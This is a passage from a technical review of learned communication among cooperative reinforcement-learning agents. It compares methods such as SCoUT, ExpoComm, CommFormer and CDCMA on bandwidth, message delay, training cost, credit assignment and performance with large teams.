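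| Football, 3 against 1 | IC3Net | 47 | +467 (12 to 428) |

Most specialised systems cut traffic by a factor of 10 to 50 with no clear change in success. The football result is unreliable because its 467% gain lies outside its own confidence interval.

The transformer's saving on the hard junction needs a different explanation, which may be that the cars had little need to communicate. They did as well as before even though dividing the traffic by 182,000 left about one bit for every 90 messages of 64 numbers. In this version of the task, the cars can see the cells around them, and *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* reported that even one cell of vision gives them time to react. The comparison included versions with 32-bit numbers and with fixed lower precision, but none without messages. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided the StarCraft battles because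 agents can often win them without messages, but Duan and colleagues found that BVME outperformed QMIX, which has no message channel, on every StarCraft map they tried.

A comparison at equal bandwidth is better evidence for DDCL. On the hard Predator-Prey task, MAGIC with DDCL used about as much traffic as MAGIC with every number rounded to 4 bits, and its success rate was 156% higher, with an interval of 99% to 228%. However, TarMAC on the hard junction did better with 4-bit numbers than with DDCL.

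The sender and receiver have to draw the same random numbers, so their generators must be synchronised. If the generators lose synchronisation, the largest possible error grows from half a rounding step to one and a half. Kapoor and colleagues leave tests of this to future work. Addresses also take up a larger share of the bandwidth when messages are very short. A 5-bit address is negligible next to a 2,048-bit message, but it is longer than a message of one or two bits.

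Other methods compress the whole message. In vector quantisation, sender and receiver hold the same table of example vectors, and the sender transmits only the position of the vector closest to its message. In a table of 256 vectors, the position takes 8 bits. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, combine this with a gate. They report using 71.4% less bandwidth and performing 181.8% better than agents that don't communicate. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a system that compresses messages with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, and reports that performance falls as compression increases.

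*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) points out that methods using compressed messages may stop working when messages get lost. Compressed messages have little redundancy, so the receiver can't easily recover the missing information.

### Messages that arrive late

A late message takes as much bandwidth as a timely one and is usually worth less. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *VIL2C*, point out that latency both delays an agent's decisions and leaves its teammates' information out of date. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, address the second problem with a system called CDCMA, where each agent decides whether a message will still be worth having when it arrives. They score a message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ as

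$$c_{ij} = G_{ij} - \lambda C_{ij}.$$

The gain $G_{ij}$ is the predicted future reward with the message minus the predicted reward without it. The cost $C_{ij}$ measures how much the delay distorts the receiver's decision. It is the divergence between the receiver's action probabilities given the sender's current information and those given the late message. If the car from the I2C example would brake with probability 0.9 given the current information and 0.5 given the late message, the cost is again 0.37. With $\lambda = 1$, the message is then worth requesting only if it raises the predicted reward by more than 0.37.

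Computing this score requires the sender's current information, which the receiver doesn't have. During training, critics therefore compute the scores, and a small network learns to predict them from the receiver's own observation and the messages it already holds. After training, an agent requests messages only from teammates with a positive predicted score.

Gao and colleagues recompute $\lambda$ for each batch of training data so that the average penalty equals the average positive gain. The average score of the messages that arrived is then never above zero, so some messages always fail the test, even when delays are short.

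They justify the divergence with a limit on how much reward the delay can cost an agent:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sqrt{C_t/2}\Big].$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $C_t$ is the divergence at step $t$ for the agent's actual policy. The bound is too loose to predict the loss. If the divergence is a constant $C$, the bound is tighter than the trivial bound of $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ only when $C$ is below $2(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.0002 for a discount factor of 0.99. It does show that the loss goes to zero as the divergence goes to zero.

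The sender also predicts its own observations for the next five steps, the longest delay in the tests, and encodes these predictions in its message. The receiver then weights each message by attention and by the score it predicted when it requested the message.

Gao and colleagues trained teams with random message delays of one to five steps. The table shows win rates in per cent on MMM2, a StarCraft battle with mixed unit types, averaged over four seeds. Each row is a separate training setting. TGCNet and G2ANet learn communication graphs for channels without delay, and CoDe is an earlier design for delayed messages.

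| Typical delay | CDCMA | TGCNet | G2ANet | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 84.4 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
| 1 step | 89.1 | 71.9 | 22.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 steps | 85.2 | 69.5 | 21.9 | 4.7 |
| 3 steps | 84.4 | 61.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| 4 steps | 82.0 | 58.6 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

CDCMA's score fell 7 points from no delay to the longest delays, and TGCNet's fell 26. CDCMA also had the best average in all 16 comparisons on four other tasks. The comparison with methods designed for delay was less fair. Gao and colleagues had to rebuild CoDe, and their version did badly on this map even with no delay. They ran DACOM, another of these methods, without the module that lets agents wait for messages, which is its main way of handling delay.

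The forecasts may matter more than the scores. In a navigation task with the longest delays, removing the forecasts hurt CDCMA more than removing any other component. Forecasting ten steps ahead did worse than forecasting five, because prediction errors build up. The staleness penalty also helped, since CDCMA did worse without it ($\lambda = 0$) on another StarCraft map.

Relaying messages causes similar delays. In a one-peer exponential graph of 20 agents, information can take five steps to cross the team. CDCMA's forecasts might help there, though Gao and colleagues tested only direct messages. They also set no bandwidth limit and assumed that requests arrive instantly. If requests travelled over the same slow channel, a reply could arrive up to ten steps after the request instead of five, so the receiver would have to predict further ahead whether a message would be useful.

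## What each method costs in training time and memory

A method that sends very little can still be slow or even impossible to train. Training has three costs, which papers often merge.

The number of environment steps measures how much experience an algorithm needs before its agents perform well. It matters most when the simulator is slow or the agents train on real machines. Time per step includes simulating the environment, running the agents and updating their networks. Total training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. GPU memory sets a limit, since a run must fit on the card.

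CommFormer can look efficient or slow depending on whether training is measured in environment steps or wall-clock time. In *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2024) call it sample-efficient, based on comparisons with other methods after equal numbers of environment steps. Vora and colleagues later trained it in the Battle game with 100 agents per team. After six days, roughly four times as long as they trained SCoUT, it had completed about 35% of its 4 million steps.

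### Processing every message

A broadcasting team doesn't have to search for recipients, but every agent must process $N-1$ messages. If the agents average their messages, as in CommNet, simulating this takes little computation, because the program can reuse one total for the whole team. With receiver attention, the program computes a score for every ordered pair of agents, which means 380 scores for 20 agents and 9,900 for 100.

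The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) passes all the agents' observations through one attention network, so in effect every agent hears from every other. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaces the attention with Mamba, a network whose computation grows more slowly than attention's as the input gets longer, and reports that it matches MAT's performance and scales better to large teams. *Oryx* (2025) describes a similar system, Sable, whose computation during execution grows only linearly with the number of agents.

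Receiving many messages also slows learning, whatever the hardware. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, trained pursuers that sent one another their raw observations, each 147 numbers long. In a team of eight, each agent received 1,029 numbers from its teammates, so its own observation, which usually matters most, made up only an eighth of its input. After training, these agents caught fewer evaders than agents trained without messages.

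The remedy was to drop messages at random during training. Each time the algorithm updates an agent's network, it drops each teammate's whole message with probability $p$ and keeps the agent's own observation. In a team of eight, the network therefore learns from 128 combinations of teammates' messages. When the agents act, they use every message but multiply the message weights by $1-p$, because the network receives more input than it usually did in training.

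Dropping 20% to 30% of messages worked best in the pursuit game, where agents trained this way did better than both the team that used every message and the team that used none. Higher dropout rates sped up early learning, but dropping the agent's own observation as well slowed it. When half the links were broken after training, agents trained with dropout still did better than agents that never communicated, but they did worse when all the links were broken. Kim and colleagues measured training speed in environment steps and don't report hours.

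### A million ways to connect five agents

A selective team has to learn who should talk to whom. Among $N$ agents there are $N(N-1)$ possible one-way links, and each can be on or off, so the number of link patterns is

$$2^{N(N-1)}.$$

Five agents have 20 possible links, which can be on or off in about a million combinations. A hundred agents have 9,900 possible links and about $10^{2980}$ combinations. A team can switch to a different combination at every step.

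No practical method searches every possible pattern of links between agents. Most let each agent choose for itself whom to message. If each of five agents either stays silent or picks one teammate, the algorithm trains five separate choices with five options each, instead of one choice among about a million patterns. CommFormer's table of links has 10,000 entries for a team of 100 agents.

Splitting the choice makes it small enough to learn, but the reward still depends on all the agents' combined actions. In the pursuit game that Vora and colleagues used, 40 pursuers can send up to 20,000 messages in a 500-step episode. They receive a reward only when they catch one of 16 evaders, and the algorithm must determine which messages helped.

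### Training a choice that has no gradient

Choosing a recipient is a discrete decision, so training can't improve it through small adjustments the way it can a continuous message. Most systems handle this with policy gradients or Gumbel-Softmax.

With a policy gradient, the agent tries options at random and repeats those that turn out better than expected. Suppose an agent sends with probability $p$, and raising an internal score $z$ raises $p$. The advantage $A$ is the difference between the reward that followed and the reward the critic predicted. The update to $z$ is proportional to

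$$A(1-p)\ \text{ after sending}, \qquad -A\,p\ \text{ after staying silent}.$$

On average, the update has the right sign, but it can be very noisy. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, sending raises the return by 0.1, and everything else the team does makes the return vary with a standard deviation of 5. The average update is 0.025, but individual updates have a standard deviation of about 2.5. It takes around 10,000 tries for the standard error to fall to the size of the average update.

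Gumbel-Softmax replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training, so that a gradient can pass through it. The program adds random noise $\varepsilon_j$ to the score $\phi_j$ of each option and computes

$$y_j = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_j+\varepsilon_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big((\phi_l+\varepsilon_l)/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to choosing a single option. Ignoring the noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at $\tau = 10$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$. To form SCoUT's groups, Vora and colleagues lower $\tau$ from 10 to 0.5 over training, but they train the send and recipient decisions with policy gradients. CommFormer adds the same kind of noise to each agent's row of scores, keeps the $K$ highest as that agent's links, and drops the noise after training.

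The best technique varies by task. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared ways of training discrete messages, which pose the same training problem as discrete recipients. Plain Gumbel-Softmax did well in some environments and failed completely in others. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023), the only method consistently among the best was a variant of DIAL's noisy channel that also rounds messages during training but ignores the rounding when computing gradients.

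When there are few enough possible codes, a designer can check them all instead of learning one by gradient. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four symbols to send. It sorted a sender's situations into 12 types and used a centrally trained teacher to estimate how each type should affect the receiver's choice of action. It then checked all 611,501 ways to split the types into four groups, one for each symbol, trained the sender to use the best one, and froze it. In a two-agent navigation task, this code scored −9.5, against −14.5 for a four-symbol code learned by gradient under the same teacher and −19.3 without messages. The learned code therefore improved on having no messages by only about half as much as the searched code did.

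The program could check every grouping because it could score each one against a fixed table of values. The researchers would have no such table for link patterns, because the value of a link depends on what the agents learn to do with it.

### Crediting one message

SCoUT reduces the noise in the policy gradient by asking what would have happened without a particular message. The messages addressed to agent $j$ arrive at the next step, where $j$ combines them by attention into a single vector, its inbox $m_j$. During training, a critic $V$ predicts $j$'s future reward from the state of the environment and this inbox. To credit sender $i$, the algorithm rebuilds the inbox without $i$'s message, $m_{j \setminus i}$, and takes the difference:

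$$\text{credit}_i = V(s, m_j) - V(s, m_{j \setminus i}).$$

Suppose agent $j$ receives three messages and weights them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the first message, the other two are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4. If the critic predicts a future reward of 7.0 with the full inbox and 6.4 with the reduced one, the first sender's credit is the difference, 0.6. Everything else is the same in both predictions, so most of the noise from the rest of the team cancels out. The algorithm doesn't have to replay the episode, and since each agent sends at most one message, a team of $N$ agents needs at most $N$ reduced inboxes per step.

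SCoUT trains the choice of recipient by comparing the chosen teammate with the average candidate, so a second critic has to evaluate every pair of agents. With 100 agents and 2,048 steps between updates, that takes about 20 million evaluations of a small network per update. A SCoUT team's traffic grows in proportion to the number of agents, $N$, but part of its training computation grows with $N^2$.

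The credit is only as accurate as the critic's predictions, and judging messages one at a time can be misleading. Two messages with the same warning would both get almost no credit. DCC's test has the same problem because it erases neighbours one at a time. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture such interactions between messages.

Before SCoUT, *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) introduced MACC, which also uses a central critic to assign counterfactual credit to each agent's messages. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt MACC for a channel where messages arrive one step late, training diverged. They attribute this to MACC crediting a message at the step when the agent sends it, before it has affected anything. SCoUT assumes the same delay but evaluates the inbox at the step when the message arrives.

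Vora and colleagues tested the counterfactual credit by replacing it with an ordinary advantage estimate and training for the same 4 million steps.

| Pursuers | Evaders caught with counterfactual credit, % | Evaders caught without it, % | Episodes without it in which the team caught at least half, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94 | 72 | 90 |
| 40 | 93 | 18 | 15 |
| 60 | 89 | 28 | 20 |
| 80 | 90 | 29 | 5 |
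| 100 | 88 | 58 | 55 |

With the credit, teams of every size caught at least half the evaders in every test episode. At 40 pursuers, removing it cut the catch rate from 93% to 18%. The effect doesn't grow steadily with team size, though it should if more messages simply meant more noise. Without the credit, the team of 100 did twice as well as the teams of 60 and 80. The larger maps were more crowded, which may have made accidental captures easier. The spreads in the results come from 20 test runs of each trained policy, so they may not show how much training runs differ.

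### Measured training times

CommFormer completed 35% of its training steps in six days at 100 against 100, so a full run would have taken about 17 days. At 81 against 81 it completed about half its steps in six days, so a full run would have taken about 12. If SCoUT finished its 4 million steps in its day and a half, CommFormer was about 11 times slower per step with 100 agents and 8 times slower with 81. Going from 81 to 100 agents increased CommFormer's estimated training time by about 43%, which is between the 23% expected if time grew in proportion to $N$ and the 52% expected if it grew with $N^2$. Some of the increase comes from simulating a bigger battle.

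CommFormer is slow partly because its agents choose their actions one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account. With 100 agents, every environment step therefore takes 100 passes through the part of the network that picks actions. CommFormer also alternates between updating the network and updating the table of links, using separate batches of experience for each.

SCoUT also takes time to tune. Vora and colleagues' search for the best number and duration of groups took about four days per game, and they considered the same search too demanding for larger teams.

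Few papers compare the training times of plain broadcast and learned selection with everything else held equal. The closest comparison is between MAT and CommFormer, because CommFormer adds a learned graph to a similar transformer design. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports how many hours several systems took to train.

| Task | MAPPO, no messages | MAGIC | MAT | CommFormer |
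|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (MetaDrive) | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Two robotic hands (Bi-DexHands) | 6 | 15 | 18 | 20 |

CommFormer took two hours longer to train than MAT on both tasks. Most of the extra time over MAPPO therefore comes from the transformer rather than from learning the links. These timings don't show how the gap grows with the size of the team.

*M2I2* (2025) compares methods on a small StarCraft map where the team has only three units. QMIX trains agents without messages, MASIA and TarMAC use receiver attention, and MAIC models teammates to write messages for them. SMS estimates how much each message contributes and selects the useful ones.

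| Method | Parameters | Memory per process, MiB | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 79,605 | 309 | 0.08 |
| TarMAC | 123,899 | 330 | 0.15 |
| MASIA | 178,348 | 358 | 0.40 |
| MAIC | 123,017 | 325 | 0.44 |
| M2I2 | 182,458 | 368 | 0.45 |
| SMS | 84,326 | 808 | 0.90 |

SMS has almost as few parameters as QMIX but takes 11 times as long per episode, and it uses the most memory by far. TarMAC, which only weights the messages it receives, takes a sixth of SMS's time. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of training time and memory use. Sun and colleagues also found that a larger network can train faster. The version of RAVEN that learns without a teacher has a larger network than CACOM on the navigation tasks and needs about as much arithmetic per decision, yet it trained in 26% to 29% of CACOM's time on the same computer.

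Using a language model to help design the agents' messages can add little training time. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a system called LMAC. Running the language model took under two minutes in total, and training an auxiliary network to find weaknesses in the messages took another 27 minutes, in runs where QMIX alone needs four to six hours. LMAC took about 6% longer to train than MASIA and MAIC.

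Time per episode is a poor guide to how many episodes a team needs to learn. Sun and colleagues recorded how many environment steps each method took to reach an 80% win rate in StarCraft, within a budget of about 2 million. The maps range from easy (8m) through hard (3s5z) to very hard (MMM2).

| Method | 8m | 3s5z | MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPLEX, no messages | 0.10 | 0.30 | not reached |
| QMIX, no messages | 0.15 | 1.15 | not reached |
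| TGCNet | 0.30 | 1.00 | not reached |
| CACOM | not reached | 0.90 | not reached |
| ExpoComm, one neighbour | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| RAVEN, without a teacher | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

On the easy map, agents that did not communicate learned faster than any that did, and on the hard map QPLEX still led by a wide margin. Only ExpoComm and RAVEN reached 80% on the hardest map. Learning to communicate therefore takes extra experience, which is wasted if the agents can win without messages.

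### When a run doesn't fit in memory

Li and colleagues don't say which methods exceeded their 40 GB GPU memory limit. On the infrastructure tasks, it must have been CommFormer, because they list it as a baseline but report no results for it there, and they say the only other missing baseline was left out because it needs agents' positions. They give no memory figures for the methods that stayed under the limit. The only training time they report is that each run took less than two days.

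CommFormer's attention probably explains much of its memory use. In ordinary attention, each agent has one query and one key (a "signature" in TarMAC). CommFormer adds a learned vector for the link between two agents to both the query and the key, so each agent has a different query and key for every teammate. If a program stores all of these, then with 100 agents, vectors of 64 numbers and a batch of 1,000 environment states, they take up about 5 GB per layer, compared with less than 0.1 GB for ordinary attention. Cutting links doesn't reduce this memory, because in Hu and colleagues' description of CommFormer, the program scores every pair of agents before blocking those without a link.

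A method that exceeds a 40 GB limit may still run on a larger card. Vora and colleagues ran CommFormer with 100 agents on an NVIDIA L40, which has 48 GB. Shrinking the batch also saves memory but makes each update noisier. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* reports cutting the batch from 1,024 to 512 to fit teams of only six and nine agents on a 24 GB card. The replay buffer, which stores the past steps that the algorithm learns from, takes memory too. Li and colleagues had to compress the observations in the MAgent games because the originals were too large to keep in it.

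## How performance changes when larger teams are trained

A team can fit in memory and finish training but still play badly. In the experiments below, researchers tested each team at its training size, so the scores show what a method can learn at that size.

### Infrastructure teams of 50 and 100

In *Large-scale Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning With Exponential Graph Information Communication*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained teams of 50 and 100 agents on three infrastructure tasks. In the first, the system works only while at least 48 of 50 components, or 95 of 100, are working. The second has the same rule, but the components' initial damage is correlated, so inspecting one reveals something about the others. In the third, two agents maintain each turbine in an offshore wind farm, and a turbine fails if any of its parts does. In all three, the team pays an extra charge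 for each step in which any agent inspects or repairs a component, so agents save money by working at the same time.

The score compares the team's discounted reward $x$ with the reward $H$ of expert-written rules:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{x - H}{|H|}.$$

Both rewards are negative because they consist of costs. A score of 65 means the team's costs were 65% below those of the expert rules, and a score of −66 means they were 66% above. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. QMIX is the same learning algorithm without messages.

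| Task | QMIX, no messages | CommNet | ExpoComm, one-peer | ExpoComm, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, 50 agents | 26.4 (3.4) | 26.1 (6.8) | 27.3 (2.3) | 28.3 (2.5) |
| Correlated, 50 agents | 24.8 (4.2) | 26.1 (16.9) | 43.8 (6.3) | 40.0 (3.2) |
| Wind farm, 50 agents | 62.5 (3.5) | 53.7 (1.3) | 64.7 (0.3) | 65.2 (0.5) |
| Uncorrelated, 100 agents | 12.9 (6.9) | −65.9 (125.0) | 27.3 (13.3) | 27.8 (5.7) |
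| Correlated, 100 agents | −40.2 (96.4) | −82.8 (48.6) | 19.2 (23.9) | 17.3 (22.7) |
| Wind farm, 100 agents | 65.6 (0.5) | 34.7 (5.3) | 65.3 (1.3) | 66.2 (0.4) |

With 100 agents, CommNet's averaged broadcast scored lower than no communication on all three tasks. Only the wind farm result is clear, with a gap of 31 points and little variation between runs. In absolute terms, CommNet's costs on that task were about 1,590, compared with about 840 without communication.

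On the uncorrelated task, CommNet's standard deviation of 125 is larger than the 79-point gap between CommNet and the silent agents. Four runs near zero and one near −300 would give the same average and spread, so one very bad run may account for most of the gap. On the correlated task, the silent agents' scores also varied widely, and the 43-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 48.

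ExpoComm's performance held up better than the silent team's as the team grew. On the uncorrelated task, the expert rules had almost the same cost at both sizes (233 and 232), so the absolute costs are easy to compare. Static ExpoComm's cost was 167 at both sizes, while the silent team's rose from 171 to 202. On the wind farm with 100 agents, messages made almost no difference.

Deng and colleagues got similar results when they ran ExpoComm themselves. With 100 agents, the one-peer version scored 28.6, 18.9 and 66.0 on the three tasks. VDN, another algorithm without messages, scored 8.1, −54.8 and 64.9, and its standard deviation on the correlated task was again about 100.

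These results don't show that broadcast itself fails with 100 agents, because CommNet also lacks ExpoComm's message memory and auxiliary loss. Without that loss, even ExpoComm's messages could hurt performance. Li and colleagues didn't test a broadcasting team with the same memory and loss. They also list the learning rates they chose for ExpoComm and the silent agents, but none for CommNet.

In Adversarial Pursuit, CommNet did about as well as ExpoComm with 25, 45 and 61 pursuers. Li and colleagues think that a view of the whole situation matters more in this game. The pursuers are large and slower than their prey, so they have to close in together, and all of them can use roughly the same information about where the prey are. CommNet's averaged messages can convey this information, but over point-to-point links they create much more traffic than ExpoComm's messages.

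### Battles from 20 to 100 agents a side

Vora and colleagues trained SCoUT and competing methods in the Battle game at four team sizes. The opposing team followed a fixed policy trained with independent deep Q-learning (IDQN), in which each agent learns for itself without messages. A team wins if it has more survivors when the game ends, after at most 200 steps. The table gives win rates in per cent.

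| Method | 20 a side | 64 a side | 81 a side | 100 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 0 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| ExpoComm, static | 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| CommFormer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDQN, no messages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three larger games, the win rates barely distinguish SCoUT from one-peer ExpoComm. Vora and colleagues tested each trained policy on 20 random seeds, and a team that wins 95% of its games would win all 20 about a third of the time. ExpoComm's win rates of 96.0% and 96.4% can't come from 20 games, because each game would count for five percentage points, so those two figures were probably calculated from a different number of games.

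The methods differ much more in how quickly they win. With 100 agents a side, SCoUT eliminated half of its opponents in 31 steps on average. ExpoComm took 101 steps and reached that point in only 80% of games. By the end, SCoUT had eliminated 99% of its opponents and ExpoComm 75%.

SCoUT's results stay steady partly because the map grows with the teams. Each team of 64 or more fills about 4% of the cells, so an agent in a team of 100 has about as many teammates and opponents nearby as an agent in a team of 64. Adding agents increases the number of simultaneous fights but not their difficulty.

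The zeros at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about the value of messages, because the IDQN team never learned to fight. It eliminated no opponents at three of the four team sizes and 7% at the other. The opponents were also trained with IDQN, so a competent IDQN team should have won some games.

The game's rewards may explain why. An agent loses 0.1 for each attack and gains 0.2 for each hit, so attacking without killing increases its reward only if more than half of its attacks hit. A kill earns 5 but takes at least five hits. Agents that start by attacking at random can easily learn to stop attacking before they discover the reward for a kill. CommFormer also eliminated nobody at any team size, but its training hadn't finished at 81 and 100 agents a side.

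One of two missing baselines is a SCoUT team with its messages removed. SCoUT trains with PPO, which improves the policy directly, and its critic uses the state of the whole battle. ExpoComm and IDQN use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Some of SCoUT's lead may come from this difference. The IDQN results don't show whether it does, because that team failed to learn.

The second is all-to-all broadcast, which Vora and colleagues argue floods large teams with irrelevant messages, though they didn't test it in Battle. Li and colleagues ran CommNet in Battle with up to 64 agents, and ExpoComm generally beat it. In the final version of the SCoUT paper, Vora and colleagues limit their claim to "homogeneous gridworld benchmarks", meaning grid games in which all the agents are alike.

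### Checking ExpoComm's result with 20 agents

ExpoComm's complete failure with 20 agents conflicts with earlier results. The one-peer version was the best method in most scenarios in Li and colleagues' own tests, which included Battle with 20 agents. SOPS, which sends messages only along the exponential graph's links, also learned the 20-agent game when Deng and colleagues trained it. So the graph isn't too sparse or too slow for a team of that size.

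With 100 agents, Deng and colleagues measured win rates of 93% for one-peer ExpoComm and 67% for the static version, close to the 96% and 65% that Vora and colleagues report. The disagreement is therefore about small teams, and several differences between the set-ups might explain it.

| | Li and colleagues | Vora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| View | 7 | radius of 3 cells |
| Map width for 20 agents | 45 as printed, probably 25 | 25 |
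| Rewards | individual, as in the official game | the game's defaults, plus 5 per kill |
| Training steps | 5 million | 4 million |
| ExpoComm's neighbour setting | appears to depend on team size | 7 at every size |
| Tuning | two learning rates tried for ExpoComm and the baselines | 16 group settings tried for SCoUT |

The views are probably identical, because a circle with a radius of 3 cells is 7 cells wide. Deng and colleagues also label their version of the game "view7" in their released code.

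Li and colleagues seem to have swapped two rows of a table, which lists map widths of 45, 60 and 70 for Battle and 25, 35 and 40 for Adversarial Pursuit. In Battle, the width determines the number of agents, and Vora and colleagues give 81 agents a side for a width of 45 and 20 for a width of 25. An example command for Li and colleagues' code also labels a run of Adversarial Pursuit with 25 pursuers "45". Both groups therefore probably ran their 20-agent battles on the same map, although the widths they report look very different.

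The rewards may also be the same. Vora and colleagues describe the 5 points for a kill as an addition to the default reward terms, but they could be part of the standard game.

Training length is a more plausible cause. Deng and colleagues report the area under each win-rate curve, which is the average win rate over 5 million training steps. One-peer ExpoComm with 100 agents averaged 49% and finished at 93%. If its win rate had jumped straight from zero to its final level, the jump would have come after about 2.4 million steps. The same calculation gives 3.8 million steps for the static version. A run that stops at 4 million steps could easily miss a jump that late, which may be why the static version scored 0% with 64 agents.

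Small teams may need more steps than large ones because agents usually share one network, so 100 agents produce five times as much experience per step as 20 do. Even so, the missing million steps would explain a score of zero only if one-peer ExpoComm learned much later with 20 agents than with 100.

The neighbour setting is another possible cause. The exponential graph has seven hop lengths for a team of 100 and five for a team of 20. Vora and colleagues used a setting of 7 throughout, but the example command uses 6 for 25 agents, which suggests that the right value depends on team size. With 20 agents, the extra hops would wrap round the ring and reach agents at irregular distances. This would waste some transmissions but seems unlikely to ruin training.

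Tuning favoured SCoUT, because Vora and colleagues searched for good group settings in Battle itself, with 64 agents, and describe no similar search for ExpoComm or CommFormer. Deng and colleagues' comparison has a related weakness. They ran GACG, the system that learns a sparse graph, with its recommended two groups, and it won 12% of battles with 100 agents. Vora and colleagues found that even four groups were too few for SCoUT with 64 agents, so a setting meant for small teams may have hurt GACG's performance.

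No single difference accounts for the zero, and several small ones may have combined. Researchers know their own method best and spend the most time on it, so a rival method's score partly depends on how well they ran it. The best check is whether a baseline reproduces its published result before it is used for comparison. ExpoComm does so with 100 agents but not with 20, so the 20-agent column shouldn't count as evidence that relay networks fail in small teams.

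### Why agents don't just ignore harmful messages

By ignoring each other's messages, broadcasting agents could perform as well as a team that doesn't communicate, but they have to learn to ignore them. An untrained network gives every input a random weight, so messages affect actions from the first step, and training has to undo this with limited experience. This is harder in large teams, where a useful message gets very little weight in CommNet's average.

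Irrelevant input has a price even when the useful information is easy to find. Linear regression gives a simple picture. Fit a linear model to $n$ examples using $p$ useless, normally distributed inputs, and the expected squared error of its predictions rises by

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The fit gives each useless input a small weight by chance. With 10,000 examples, one useless message of 64 numbers adds 0.6% of the noise variance. If a receiver concatenates 99 such messages, it has 6,336 useless inputs, and the extra error is 1.7 times the noise variance.

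Averaging keeps the input at 64 numbers, so this problem affects CommNet much less than designs that concatenate messages. However, real training is harder than regression because rewards are very noisy and a receiver has to keep relearning what the messages mean as the senders' networks change.

Kim, Cho and Sung trained pursuers on all of their teammates' raw observations, and these did worse than pursuers that did not communicate. *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* (2020) compared ordinary dense attention with a sparse form on robot tasks such as covering an area and moving into formation. The agents with sparse attention learned faster, which the paper attributes to their use of information from the teammates that mattered most.

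Broadcast can also make agents fail together. In a team of 100, any two agents' CommNet averages have 98 of their 99 messages in common, so all agents receive almost the same signal. Suppose each agent neglects a badly worn component 1% of the time, and the system fails when six or more components fail. If the agents make these mistakes independently, the system fails about once in 1,900 occasions. If a misleading common signal causes them all to make the mistake at once, it fails once in 100 occasions, about 19 times as often, even though each agent is as reliable as before.

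Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, studied shared errors directly, in agents that follow hand-written rules and don't learn. Four agents start in the corners of a 50×50 grid and look for a hidden target. Each sees a 5×5 area, keeps a probability for every cell and walks towards the likeliest one. In the main broadcast scheme, an agent sends its five likeliest cells at every step, and a receiver updates its belief $b$ in cell $c$ by

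$$b'(c) \propto b(c) + \sum_{j} w_j\, m_j(c), \qquad w_j = \frac{1/H_j}{\sum_{k} 1/H_k}.$$

Here $m_j(c)$ is the probability that sender $j$ reports, and $H_j$ is the sender's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. Senders with lower entropy therefore get more weight.

If one agent wrongly puts 60% of its belief on one cell while the other three still have no idea, its message gets about half of the total weight, and each receiver's belief in the wrong cell rises from 0.04% to about 23%. At the next step, the three receivers send this belief back. The first agent treats it as new evidence, and its own belief rises from 60% to 68%, although no agent has observed anything new. Farr and colleagues call the result malignant epistemic herding, which they define as a team's beliefs nearly agreeing while the team still fails the task.

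The figures below are percentages, apart from the message counts. An episode succeeds if two of the four agents reach the target within 200 steps, except in the column for all four agents.

| What agents send | Success | Success if all four must arrive | Messages per episode | Failed episodes with herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 | 1.6 | 0 | not measured |
| Likeliest cell, every step | 38.8 | 38.5 | 1,856 | 96.3 |
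| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63.9 | 61.1 | 1,537 | 99.0 |
| Five likeliest cells, gated | 73.4 | 69.8 | 19 | 6.2 |

The gated agents send a message only when their entropy has changed by at least 0.2 since their last one. This stops them from counting the same evidence repeatedly, and they succeed more often with about 1% of the messages. Broadcasting only the most likely cell worked slightly worse than sending nothing when two agents had to reach the target. When all four had to reach it, any kind of message helped a lot, because silent agents rarely all found the target on their own.

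A trained team might learn to discount repeated messages, and Farr and colleagues expect that learned protocols would suppress herding. Their experiment shows how herding can arise, but not that it caused CommNet's poor scores. They varied the grid size but kept the team at four agents, so they didn't measure whether herding gets worse as teams grow. The closest sign of herding in a trained team comes from Singh and colleagues' StarCraft search, where broadcasting units gathered at one point.

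### Which tasks suit which method

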